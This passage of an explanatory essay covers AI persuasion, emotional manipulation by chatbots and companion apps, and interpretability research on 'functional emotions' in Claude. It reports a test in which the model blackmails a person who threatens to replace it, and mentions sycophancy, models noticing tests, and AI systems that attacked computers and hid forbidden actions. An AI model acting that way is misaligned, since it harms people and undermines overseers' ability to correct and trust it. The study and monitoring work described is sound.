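Most of the effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of instructing a model to use facts varied from one model to another.

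### What personal details add

People have worried about tailored persuasion since long before chatbots, but the evidence that tailoring makes persuasion more effective is inconsistent. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 820 people took part in short debates against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal information about the participant. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 82% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a human without it. An increase of that size would raise a 50% probability to just under 65%. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21% compared with a human, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

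Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so neither directly measures how much tailoring helped GPT-4. Dividing one by the other suggests that personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about half, but the estimates are too imprecise to reveal much about the true size. The experiment, with about 150 debates in each condition, was also far smaller than the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tried three ways of tailoring arguments. These used people's stated reasons for their opinions and, in two cases, details such as age and political party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

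The larger study provides stronger evidence about political opinions, but a list of demographic details contains much less than a companion app may know about a user. If someone has told the app about their divorce, debts and insomnia, the model could use those details to choose a good moment as well as a good argument, and neither experiment tested that.

### Fear, guilt and the step from opinion to action

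In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a question about public policy, investment or food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other half, they gave it the goal without the techniques and told it not to deceive.

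In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30% of its replies when told to and in 9% when not. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards on most measures of opinion, but the version told to manipulate was no more persuasive than the other. On other topics, it did better on some measures, such as strengthening people's existing views about investments and reversing their preferences between supplements.

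People's beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it disparaged a group of people. This does not prove that appealing to guilt makes the model less persuasive, because the model chose its techniques during the conversation and may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

Conversations with AI models can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

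The second of these experiments compared eight strategies, including one that aimed to arouse emotion. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still increased signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. The emotional strategy fell between these two, and all eight increased signing. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, for whom a few minutes' attention and a direct request may have been enough.

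The evidence suggests that giving people many arguments changes their political opinions more than appealing to their emotions does. For getting people to act, it favours neither approach, because an emotional appeal did about as well as several unemotional ones. Early writers on affective computing expected machines to influence people mainly by handling their feelings skilfully, but the most persuasive systems so far have relied on supplying a lot of information, some of it unreliable.

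### Advertising inside a chatbot

Shopping is closer to what Bickmore and Picard had in mind. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest. People who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

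Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others talked to one of five language models. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, averaged over all participants. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
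|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled that share, and all five models were about equally persuasive. The label and warning had no significant effect on what people chose, perhaps because a label identifies the sponsored product but not which sentences are meant to promote it.

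The chatbots almost always described sponsored books in more emotional and glowing language than the others, so the study could not show whether this language helped. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot expressed doubts about the alternatives or described them in a few flat words. Unlike the political persuaders, these chatbots succeeded partly by saying less about the alternatives. Fitting the description to the reader's tastes was also associated with more sponsored choices.

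Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet only 30% to 39% of people in each group kept theirs, and people the chatbot had persuaded were no less likely to do so. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the chatbot had created real conviction. It could equally mean that most people did not care much which book they had. If so, the choice of book was an unimportant decision, the kind that a likeable source influences most according to Bickmore and Picard's theory. The result may then not apply to major decisions such as taking out a mortgage.

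*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which telling customers that the seller was an AI cut purchases by more than 79%. People who open a chatbot today already know it is an AI, so this disclosure has presumably lost most of its effect.

Companies have a strong motive to try advertising, since language models are expensive to run and their use has grown faster than revenue. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, although advertising in chat was earlier described publicly as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the model's answers and not let them influence those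 answers. Anthropic said the following month that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising. Meta had already announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose which advertisements to show them on its other services. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, companion apps also earn money from advertising, as well as from subscriptions and in-app purchases.

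A labelled advertisement below an answer resembles the chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, which had little effect. The experiment gives much more reason to worry about a model instructed to favour a sponsor in its own words. Such a model is a new form of Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's financial software, and a user would find its favouritism very hard to detect from the conversation alone.

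### Strangers and trusted companions

Almost all of this evidence comes from single conversations with an unfamiliar machine. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes conversations recorded over several sessions, notes that studies often measure opinions immediately after one exposure. The human persuaders in the contest with AI were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

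*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how trust changes with experience. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they didn't see the correct answers, they were no more likely to follow the reliable model (38%) than the unreliable one (48%).

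Bickmore and Picard had expected agents to earn trust over time. In these experiments, people tended to trust the model from the start and trusted it less only after seeing that it had been wrong. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, which suggests that an emotional appeal can help even when the question is about physics. But five conversations about puzzles are not a long-term relationship, and political opinions and questions of value rarely have answers that people can check.

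The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues came closer to a relationship. It measured reliance, which included both acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. A friendlier model raised reliance only slightly, while discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points out of 100. This gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People may therefore follow a machine's advice more because they confide in it than because it is friendly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the measure combines following advice with other things and relies on self-reports.

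A companion could also overcome two obstacles that limit persuasion by a stranger. First, most people will not spend a quarter of an hour discussing politics with a chatbot unless someone pays them, but many users of companion apps already talk for that long because they enjoy it. Emotional attachment might then matter mainly because it keeps people in the conversation, where they are persuaded by the arguments. Second, the effects of one conversation fade, but a companion could return to the subject every evening. This repetition might sustain the effect or make the user suspicious, and no experiment has yet shown which is more likely.

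The prediction that agents would be more persuasive than passive advertising has partly held. Chatbots that argued for a product or an opinion were much more effective than a prominent position in a list or a written message, but they didn't need to earn people's trust first. Whether trust makes them more persuasive is still unknown.

The prediction about manipulation and control is untested. It concerns people who already rely on an agent to decide what to believe and value, so a proper experiment would have to use that reliance to change their minds about something they care about. An ethics committee would be right to hesitate over such a study, but a company could carry out much the same experiment without ethics review by changing the opinions its companion app expresses.

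## Whether machines act on emotions of their own

In every case so far, the influence served a company, a campaign or nobody in particular. In 1995 Picard was more worried about a machine with motives of its own. She thought the worst that could come of machines that recognise and induce emotion was malicious manipulation, and that they were much less sinister than a computer that acts on emotion, for which her main example was HAL.

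### The computer in "2001"

HAL runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film and the novel by Arthur C. Clarke. It talks fluently, says it feels better, and can see when an astronaut is upset. In the film it becomes afraid that the crew will disconnect it, and in the novel it is torn between telling the truth and concealing it. HAL kills all but one of the crew. Picard also described the M5, a *Star Trek* computer that takes charge of a starship, concludes that people are trying to kill it, and fires on friendly ships.

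She read these stories as warning that a computer that can express itself emotionally "will some day act emotionally, and the consequences will be tragic". She did not think research should therefore stop, and compared that reaction to the "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines, which Alan Turing had answered in 1950. But she saw a dilemma. Emotion helps people decide what matters, so a machine without something like emotion would probably never be very intelligent, while a machine that had it would be flexible, creative and hard to predict. Fixed rules would not solve the problem. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics can conflict with one another, and she thought a robot guided only by laws would be as bad at making decisions as Damasio's patients.

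She wrote that it was too late to keep computers away from life-and-death tasks, since commercial airliners already relied on them. She suggested that such computers should either have no emotions or have to pass the equivalent of a pilot's psychological tests. In a footnote she asked whether a computer should have emotional autonomy if it might value its own survival above human life and harm people who tried to modify it or switch it off. Developers now test their models for such behaviour.

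### Four kinds of machine

Picard sorted machines by whether they could perceive emotion and whether they could express it.

| | Cannot express emotion | Can express emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot perceive emotion** | I. Most computers of 1995, which she ranked below a dog in emotional skill | II. Computers with natural voices or faces, such as a Macintosh that smiled when someone inserted a disk |
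| **Can perceive emotion** | III. A teaching program that adjusts to the pupil's mood without displaying one | IV. A program that does both, which she thought could be truly "personal" and "user-friendly" |

Today's assistants belong in the fourth category, although most perceive and express emotion only through words. Picard expected the third category to reassure people who were uneasy about emotional computers. It has not, because it also includes software that silently analyses job candidates' faces, a practice that hardly anyone in the British poll approved of.

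The table leaves out both of the dangers she ranked, machines that induce emotion and machines that act on their own emotions. She excluded the second kind because their ethical implications went beyond the scope of her essay. A machine in the fourth category would not have to be driven by its emotions, she wrote, so designers could give it a friendly voice without giving it a motive to kill.

### Whether manipulation was nothing new

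Picard ranked manipulation lower because it was already common in films, marketing and politics, and she asked her student why researchers should not use computers to understand it better. Her 2003 article gave everyday examples, such as playing music to cheer up a friend or exercising to improve one's own mood. These show that changing someone's feelings can be acceptable, but they are a poor guide to what a company's chatbot might do, because the person playing music wants the friend to feel better and the person exercising is manipulating only herself.

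Her comparison with films and advertisements is more relevant, but a chatbot, unlike either of them, can change its approach when a person is unmoved. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models were more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, while personal details about the listener added very little. This suggests that the exchange itself matters more than personalisation, although the models in those experiments had far less information about people than a companion app might.

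A chatbot also doesn't get tired, and one model can keep millions of people company every night, while salespeople and party volunteers are limited in number and have to go home in the evening. No experiment has measured what this persistence adds over months or years, but even if each conversation were no more manipulative than a decent advertisement, the total effect could be much larger.

Perhaps the most important difference from older kinds of emotional manipulation is that conversations with a chatbot are private. Rivals, journalists and regulators can watch a political broadcast and complain about it, but nobody else sees what a chatbot tells a lonely user, and it will tell the next user something different. Picard was right that emotional manipulation is familiar, but people have learned to live with the older kinds partly because they can see what others are shown.

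### Expression, function and feeling

The question of whether a machine "has emotions" combines three questions, one of which is whether it expresses them. Picard pointed out in 2003 that the Macintosh had displayed a smiling face to its users for years, and few people thought it was happy. It is easier for a machine than for a person to express an emotion without feeling it.

Another question is whether a machine has internal states that work like emotions, changing what it attends to and what it does next. Picard described a robot with 61 degrees of freedom for which her colleague Cynthia Breazeal was developing a controller. The robot was expensive and could damage itself by moving badly, so Breazeal wanted to give it internal warnings that would work like emotions and steer it away from such movements. These states need not be visible. Picard's example was Spock in *Star Trek*, who has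 emotions but suppresses them so well that most people think he has none.

Picard doubted that computers would ever feel anything, and when she wrote of a computer being "frustrated", she meant only that it had received too much conflicting information. In the film, a crewman remarks that nobody can truly say whether HAL has real feelings. A state that works like fear and makes a machine attack people is equally dangerous whether or not the machine feels afraid, so Picard's greater danger requires only the functional kind of emotion.

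### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A language model might develop states similar to the warnings of Breazeal's robot during training, even though nobody designs it to have them. Representing emotions helps it predict what a frustrated customer or a desperate character will do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

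They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experienced that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as it processed each story. For each emotion e, they then calculated a vector:

v(e) = average activity in stories about e − average activity across all the emotions

Finally, they removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text. This left a direction, or vector, in the model's internal activity for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". The vectors for similar emotions pointed in similar directions, and they differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, the same two dimensions psychologists usually find in people. The researchers were not surprised, since a model trained on so much human writing would be expected to group emotion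 words sensibly.

A better test checked whether the vectors responded to the meaning of a message. In one example, a user writes that they feel great and that all their pain is gone after taking some Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active even though the user sounded just as cheerful, so its activity reflected the danger and not the user's mood.

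The researchers also found that the "loving" vector was more active just before the reply than at the end of the user's message. This held for all eight test messages, including one in which the user called the model's last answer useless. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better than activity during the user's message did. Simulated empathy in this model thus has an identifiable internal precursor, unlike the apology in Klein's text box.

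### What changing the representations did

Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They scored each activity with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. They then added emotion vectors to the model's internal activations, the technique that Kirk and colleagues used to make a model friendlier. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would choose the one whose score changed about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

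These were stated preferences, so the researchers also tested the model's behaviour, using a scenario that resembles the plot of *2001*. In a fictional company, the model learns that someone is about to restrict or replace it, and it can blackmail that person over a secret. In one version of the story, the unaltered model did so 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail much more common, and adding "calm" made it much rarer. When "calm" was strongly suppressed, the model often exposed the secret to the whole company without making any demand first.

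The experiment shows that these representations affect behaviour, because the researchers changed them directly. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model will behave this way in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the story to provide a motive and an opportunity, and they had to use an early version of the model because the final one too often identified the scenario as a test. They stress that emotion concepts are only one of many influences on such behaviour. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, since Anthropic does not release Claude's internal workings.

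Functional emotions can also accompany good behaviour. In another transcript, a user asked for ways to keep young, low-income players spending money on a game of chance. The "angry" vector was active as the model listed the harms this would do, and the model refused. The researchers only observed this case, so the anger may not have contributed to the refusal. Still, the case fits Picard's view that good decisions need something like emotion, and it suggests that a model without functional emotions might not be safer.

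### What this leaves open about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say they do not imply any subjective experience. Some of their results also make the model look rather unlike HAL. The model uses the same representations for a user, for its own replies and for any character in a story, so they are not specific to Claude. The researchers compare the model to an author who keeps track of what each character feels, which an author can do without sharing those feelings.

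The activity is also short-lived. It tracks the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting signal of how the assistant "feels" throughout a conversation. They trained a detector to find one, and it did well on most of their artificial dialogues, but the passages it responded to most strongly in ordinary documents had little emotional content. A lasting state might still exist in a form the detector could not find, and the model can always draw on earlier parts of the conversation.

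None of this proves that the model feels nothing, because nobody knows whether feeling requires a lasting state or an owner. Picard's doubt that computers will ever have feelings remains untested. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford University, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us anything about those in brains. The group also thinks the experiments show that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models, which is close to what Picard had in mind when she mentioned pilots.

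### Seeing what the machine feels

Picard proposed that if scientists insisted on giving computers internal emotional states, people should be able to observe them. If HAL's crewmates had been able to see its state at all times, they would have noticed its fear as soon as it learned they planned to turn it off. If they had then thought sensibly, she wrote, the story would not have worked. She hoped it would never be possible to hurt a computer's feelings, but if it was, she thought the computer should not be able to hide them.

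This would have been simple in the systems she knew, where a designer could give a computer a short list of possible states and have it display the current one. Nobody wrote such a list for a language model, so researchers have to discover its states before they can observe them. They would also have to monitor those states continually, since the activity changes from phrase to phrase, and work out whether a burst of "afraid" activity concerns the assistant, the user or a character in a story.

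The model's own words are an unreliable substitute. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector was highly active while the model decided what to do, but the email it wrote was careful and professional. Developers have also relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore focusing on methods that inspect models' internal activity directly.

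The method that comes closest to Picard's display translates this activity into ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first receives a list of numbers, h, that records the original model's activity at one moment, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces an estimate of the numbers, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², so the first copy learns to write descriptions from which the second can rebuild the numbers more accurately. Eventually, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

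To check that the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet about a hungry man and a carrot. The description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as they intended about half the time.

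But the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers, even if they are false. For instance, when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who did not appear in the text. Descriptions usually get the theme right but can get the details wrong, so researchers trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring words. Applied to HAL, such a tool might correctly report a fear of disconnection but attribute the threat to the wrong astronaut.

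There is also no independent record of what a model "believes" or "fears" to compare a description with. So when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicions that a conversation was a test, they could only check whether the suspicions appeared where one would expect. They found them more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the tests were more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects something real, but it cannot show that any particular description is correct.

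According to Lindsey, translating a model's activity into text is proving practical, but fully explaining its mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed products, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had also stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to more immediate problems.

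Picard wanted the people who live with a machine to see its state, but at present only the developer sees it, if anyone does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their tool for some freely available models, but someone talking to a commercial companion app has no way to see its state.

### Which danger was greater

Researchers have measured manipulation in products people use, such as companion apps, and OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The evidence that machines act on functional emotions, however, comes mainly from tests, and the clearest evidence comes from tests in which researchers turned a model's emotions up or down.

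However, AI systems have now behaved harmfully outside tests too. Lindsey mentions that they have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Nobody has shown that anything like desperation caused these incidents, but Lindsey's team investigates what models were "thinking" in such cases and may eventually find out.

Picard's ranking is still defensible if it is about how severe the harm could be. A flattering chatbot can ruin a marriage or a business, but a system that controls important equipment and acts on something like fear could kill many people at once. The ranking was wrong as a guide to which danger would need attention first, because manipulation became a widespread problem while researchers still mostly had to provoke machines into acting on anything like emotion.

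The forecast that a computer able to express emotion would someday act emotionally has partly come true. Functional emotions influence what a current model does, but no one has traced a tragedy to them. Picard had hoped that designers could build machines that expressed emotion without being driven by it. Claude developed both traits together, because both came from learning to predict human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion representations also influence how sycophantic the model is, so a machine's functional emotions may be part of how it manipulates people. The danger of manipulation and the danger of machines acting on their own emotions are therefore less separate than Picard's ranking assumed.

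## Design safeguards that researchers proposed

In her 1995 report, Picard wanted people to be able to see a machine's emotional state and proposed that the machine also show them what emotions it had read in them. Over the next ten years, she and her colleagues suggested several more safeguards, some of which appeared in prototypes. They ran a separate experiment on only one, the ethical contract, and measured how people felt about it rather than whether it protected them.

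### Showing people what the machine has read

Picard's first proposal, which she called "affective symmetry", was that a computer that infers users' emotions should show them what it has inferred. Users could ignore the display or turn it off, but she guessed that they would leave it on. She compared the idea to crude videophones that she and her colleagues at Bell Labs had experimented with about ten years earlier, when they found that they liked to see the image the other person was getting of them.

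She thought the display would help developers find errors and help people whose expressions others often misunderstand, because friends and colleagues rarely give precise feedback. These reasons had little to do with manipulation, but the display would also address a problem with today's chatbots, whose users cannot see what a model infers from their words.

Suppose the woman who wrote to her assistant at 4:10 a.m. saw its interpretation, "grieving, worried about losing her home," beside her message. If she had just had a baby instead, she could correct the mistake before it affected later replies. If the interpretation was right, she would learn how much her message had revealed.

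However, a language model can reply without choosing an emotion label. It would have to produce one for the display, and that label might not match whatever had shaped the reply. The labels would also often be wrong, as they were in Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, and a user who repeatedly reads that she sounds anxious may start to believe it.

Klein's program did something similar in words when it told players how frustrated they sounded and asked whether that was about right. The players had just rated their own frustration, so this revealed nothing hidden. But the feedback was part of the support that kept them playing longer, and Klein wanted later experiments to test whether it would be enough without the apology and sympathy. If so, accurately showing people their feelings could also influence them, because people like to be understood.

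The MIT Media Lab offers a version of this safeguard by letting its research participants ask to be alerted to anything an experiment may reveal about them.

### Control over sensing and influence

Picard (2000) expected affective technology to succeed best when it served users' needs and stayed under their control. Her example was a wearable "DJ" that chose music partly by measuring how much its owner's skin sweated. It learned which songs calmed or energised the owner. It would not try to cheer the owner up unless told to, and the owner could switch it off at any time. She wrote that affective systems should ideally never impose anything on users who have not indicated that they want it.

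In 1995 Picard imagined people controlling what others could learn from their devices. An office worker might let colleagues see only disgust, pleasure, interest or no emotion at all. The MIT Media Lab similarly pledges to use sharing methods that require informed consent. According to Cowie, Baumann and Döring went further, arguing that anyone who learns about a person's feelings must not exploit that person's vulnerabilities, even if the person shared the information willingly.

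Klein distinguished emotional support from mind control by whether the user was in control. He thought the use of a program like his should be voluntary, a way for people to manage their own feelings. He admitted that his experiment did not meet this standard, because the players did not know what the program was for. He wanted to find out whether people would accept such a program if they knew about it beforehand.

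It is harder to give people control over a conversation than over a music player. They can cover a camera, but they cannot easily stop a language model from inferring their feelings from a message it has to understand to answer. They have more control over how the model influences them, since they can ask it to leave out sympathy or look for flaws in a plan.

But Picard allowed the DJ to act on instructions that users gave "directly or indirectly", and a product that follows indirect instructions can still work against its users. Someone who presses the thumbs-up button under a flattering answer has, in a sense, asked for more flattery. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 used such signals.

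Some products offer part of this control. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, it let users read and delete the notes the system had saved about them. From April 2025, ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations, so the notes no longer covered everything that might influence a reply.

### Machines without an "I"

According to Picard, the researchers who built Klein's program were careful not to have it call itself "I" or give any other misleading hint of a self. She thought only its use of English still suggested a person.

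The researchers did not test a version that used "I", so their experiment does not show whether avoiding the word helped. Avoiding it did not prevent emotional influence, and an apology from "this computer" still suggests that someone is sorry.

The group did not follow this rule when it built Laura a few years later. Today's assistants routinely say "I", and some companion apps go much further and plead with users who say goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues documented.

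Stopping machines from claiming feelings, needs or a life between conversations would make more sense than a crude ban on the word "I". "I couldn't open your file" is useful and misleads hardly anyone, while "Your friend missed you today" is much more misleading even though it avoids the word.

Such a rule might reduce false beliefs more than it reduces attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew attached to models that claimed to have feelings, although most participants did not believe that AI is conscious. Those models were also friendlier in other ways, so the trial cannot show how much those claims contributed to the attachment.

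### Roles, limits and regular check-ins

At the end of his chapter on ethics, Klein discussed the argument that machines must display their abilities and limitations. This was already a principle of good interface design, but he thought violating it also had ethical consequences. Computers are good at passing on messages and storing information, especially when they make clear what data they keep and use. When they imitate human behaviour, they can easily create illusions and raise expectations they cannot satisfy.

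Cowie understood that developers might be reluctant to advertise the weaknesses of something they had worked on for years, but he considered failing to do so a real ethical problem. He also repeated the philosopher Aaron Sloman's advice to analyse everything a function involves before claiming that a machine can perform it. By that standard, a company would have to say what empathy requires before calling its chatbot empathetic.

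Bickmore and Picard advised designers to make the roles of the user and the program very clear from the start, and to have the program check in from time to time and make adjustments. They recommended this partly because it makes people feel "understood and cared for", so conversations that keep a user's expectations realistic may also strengthen the user's bond with the program.

Picard reported in 2003 that Laura was open about her limited abilities, but people still grew fond of her. The experiment did not include a version of Laura that hid these limits, so her openness may have prevented worse misunderstandings.

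Klein wanted to test whether his program would work as well if it stated more explicitly that it could not feel. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with labelled advice suggest that such a statement would change little. Warnings about what a chatbot is doing seem to work better, as they did in *AI Watchdog*.

People may also need to know what a machine will not do. Suppose an elderly man who lives alone tells a companion app every morning how he slept. After a few months, he half assumes that the app would alert someone if he missed a day. He needs a notice that the app never contacts anyone. A notice that his companion is not a real person would not correct his assumption, because he already knows that.

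An app's designers might never think of writing a notice that it cannot make calls, because they already know that it can't. Cowie suggested asking users or their representatives to identify likely misunderstandings during a product's design, though he did not think there was a simple way to prevent them all.

Some companies have adopted parts of this advice. In late 2024, Character.AI announced that it would show a notice in every chat that the character is not a real person, and an alert after an hour of use. In August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. Neither alert includes a question about whether the relationship is doing the user any good, which is closer to what Bickmore and Picard had in mind. Users' answers might not be reliable, since someone very attached to a companion has a reason to say that everything is fine.

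### A contract about feelings

Reynolds and Picard proposed that designers offer users an "ethical contract". People who start using an emotion-sensing system accept its designers' decisions, often without knowing what they are. Reynolds and Picard based the proposal on contractualism, the view that moral principles must be justifiable to each person. Designers should therefore state their decisions openly, so that each user can accept or reject them. They considered website privacy policies an early form of such contracts.

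They tested the idea with an online questionnaire in 2004. Of 125 responses, 64 were complete and free of errors. Each participant read four scenarios, one each for joy, anger, sadness and excitement, in which a computer detected the emotion and passed it to a website that recommended music or news. In one scenario, a camera recorded a person's face and a pressure-sensitive mouse measured their muscle tension while they listened to a song at home.

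The researchers randomly assigned 31 of the participants to read a contract with each scenario. The contract explained how the system detected the emotion and promised that the data would be anonymous, available only to the website's users, and used only for recommendations. The other 33 read the scenarios without a contract. Everyone then rated the effect on their privacy from 1 ("completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected").

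The average was 3.4 with a contract and 2.6 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Even with a contract, people leaned slightly towards feeling that the system invaded their privacy. The contract did not significantly affect how comfortable they felt or whether they would use the system.

The experiment measured whether people felt that a system respected their privacy. It could not show that a contract protected their privacy, because there was no sensor and no data to protect. A company could get the same improvement in ratings with a contract it did not intend to keep.

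The contract group also had to imagine that they had used the system for a month and found that it behaved "just as the contract dictates", which real users can rarely know. The contract's terms were generous too. A contract that openly stated that the company would sell data about people's sadness to advertisers would probably have lowered the ratings. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of having a contract from the effects of good terms and of knowing that the company had honoured them.

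The result is also less certain than it appears. The published statistics are consistent with an analysis that treated all 256 ratings as independent, but each person gave four ratings, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. Nearly all the participants had been to university, so the study provides little evidence about people who might struggle to understand a contract. Reynolds and Picard called the study a tentative first step and wanted to repeat it with real sensors.

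A contract is also harder to write for a language model, because the developer cannot list everything the model will do. Reynolds and Picard assumed that a machine mostly carries out its designers' choices, and they quoted a student who said that a computer's decisions are ones "somebody else made before". That was true of Klein's program, but nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should flatter people. A contract would therefore have to focus on the developer's own conduct. For example, a companion app's maker could promise not to reward the model for prolonging conversations, and not to time subscription offers using what people say when they are upset. Users would need an outside auditor to check both promises.

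### Educating users

Bickmore and Picard warned that agents might one day manipulate and even control people, and wrote that educating users about what agents can do was "one important step" towards preventing this. They did not describe or test any way of educating users.

General knowledge does not seem to help much, judging by the results of Shi and colleagues and of *AI Watchdog*. Klein expected people to learn to resist manipulation, but only if they notice it.

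Explanations during a conversation, like those in Smith and colleagues' interface, are more promising. But that interface depended on a record of the chatbot's tactics, and users of commercial products cannot see such a record.

Education also makes users responsible for protecting themselves, including those least able to do so. A lonely teenager using a chatbot late at night is unlikely to remember a school lesson about persuasive design. A few simple facts might still be worth teaching, such as assistants' tendency to agree with their users.

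### From advice to principles and standards

In September 2010, a working group of two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and the other for arts and humanities, drew up five principles of robotics. According to Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, the organisers had not asked for principles. The academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing them.

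The fourth principle concerns emotional manipulation most directly. As Winfield quotes it in *The Ethical Roboticist*, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. Another principle requires that it be clear who is legally responsible for each robot. The principles were meant to inform debate and are not binding, but Cowie thought they gave common worries an official status. He also saw no good reason to apply them to robots but not to virtual agents, a category that would include today's companion apps.

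The fourth principle would be difficult to apply to those apps. The words "designed" and "to exploit" suggest intent, so a company whose model became possessive during training could say it had not designed the model to deceive anyone. The requirement to be transparent about a chatbot's machine nature applies whatever the company intended, but most users already know they are talking to a machine. Vulnerable users are also hard to identify, since a confident adult may be vulnerable for a few months after a divorce.

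Critics have also objected to how the principles describe robots. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, asked whether the fourth principle describes robots correctly. Cowie noted that the principles seem to treat robots as tools no matter how closely their intelligence and emotions come to resemble ours, which many people would consider the opposite of ethical.

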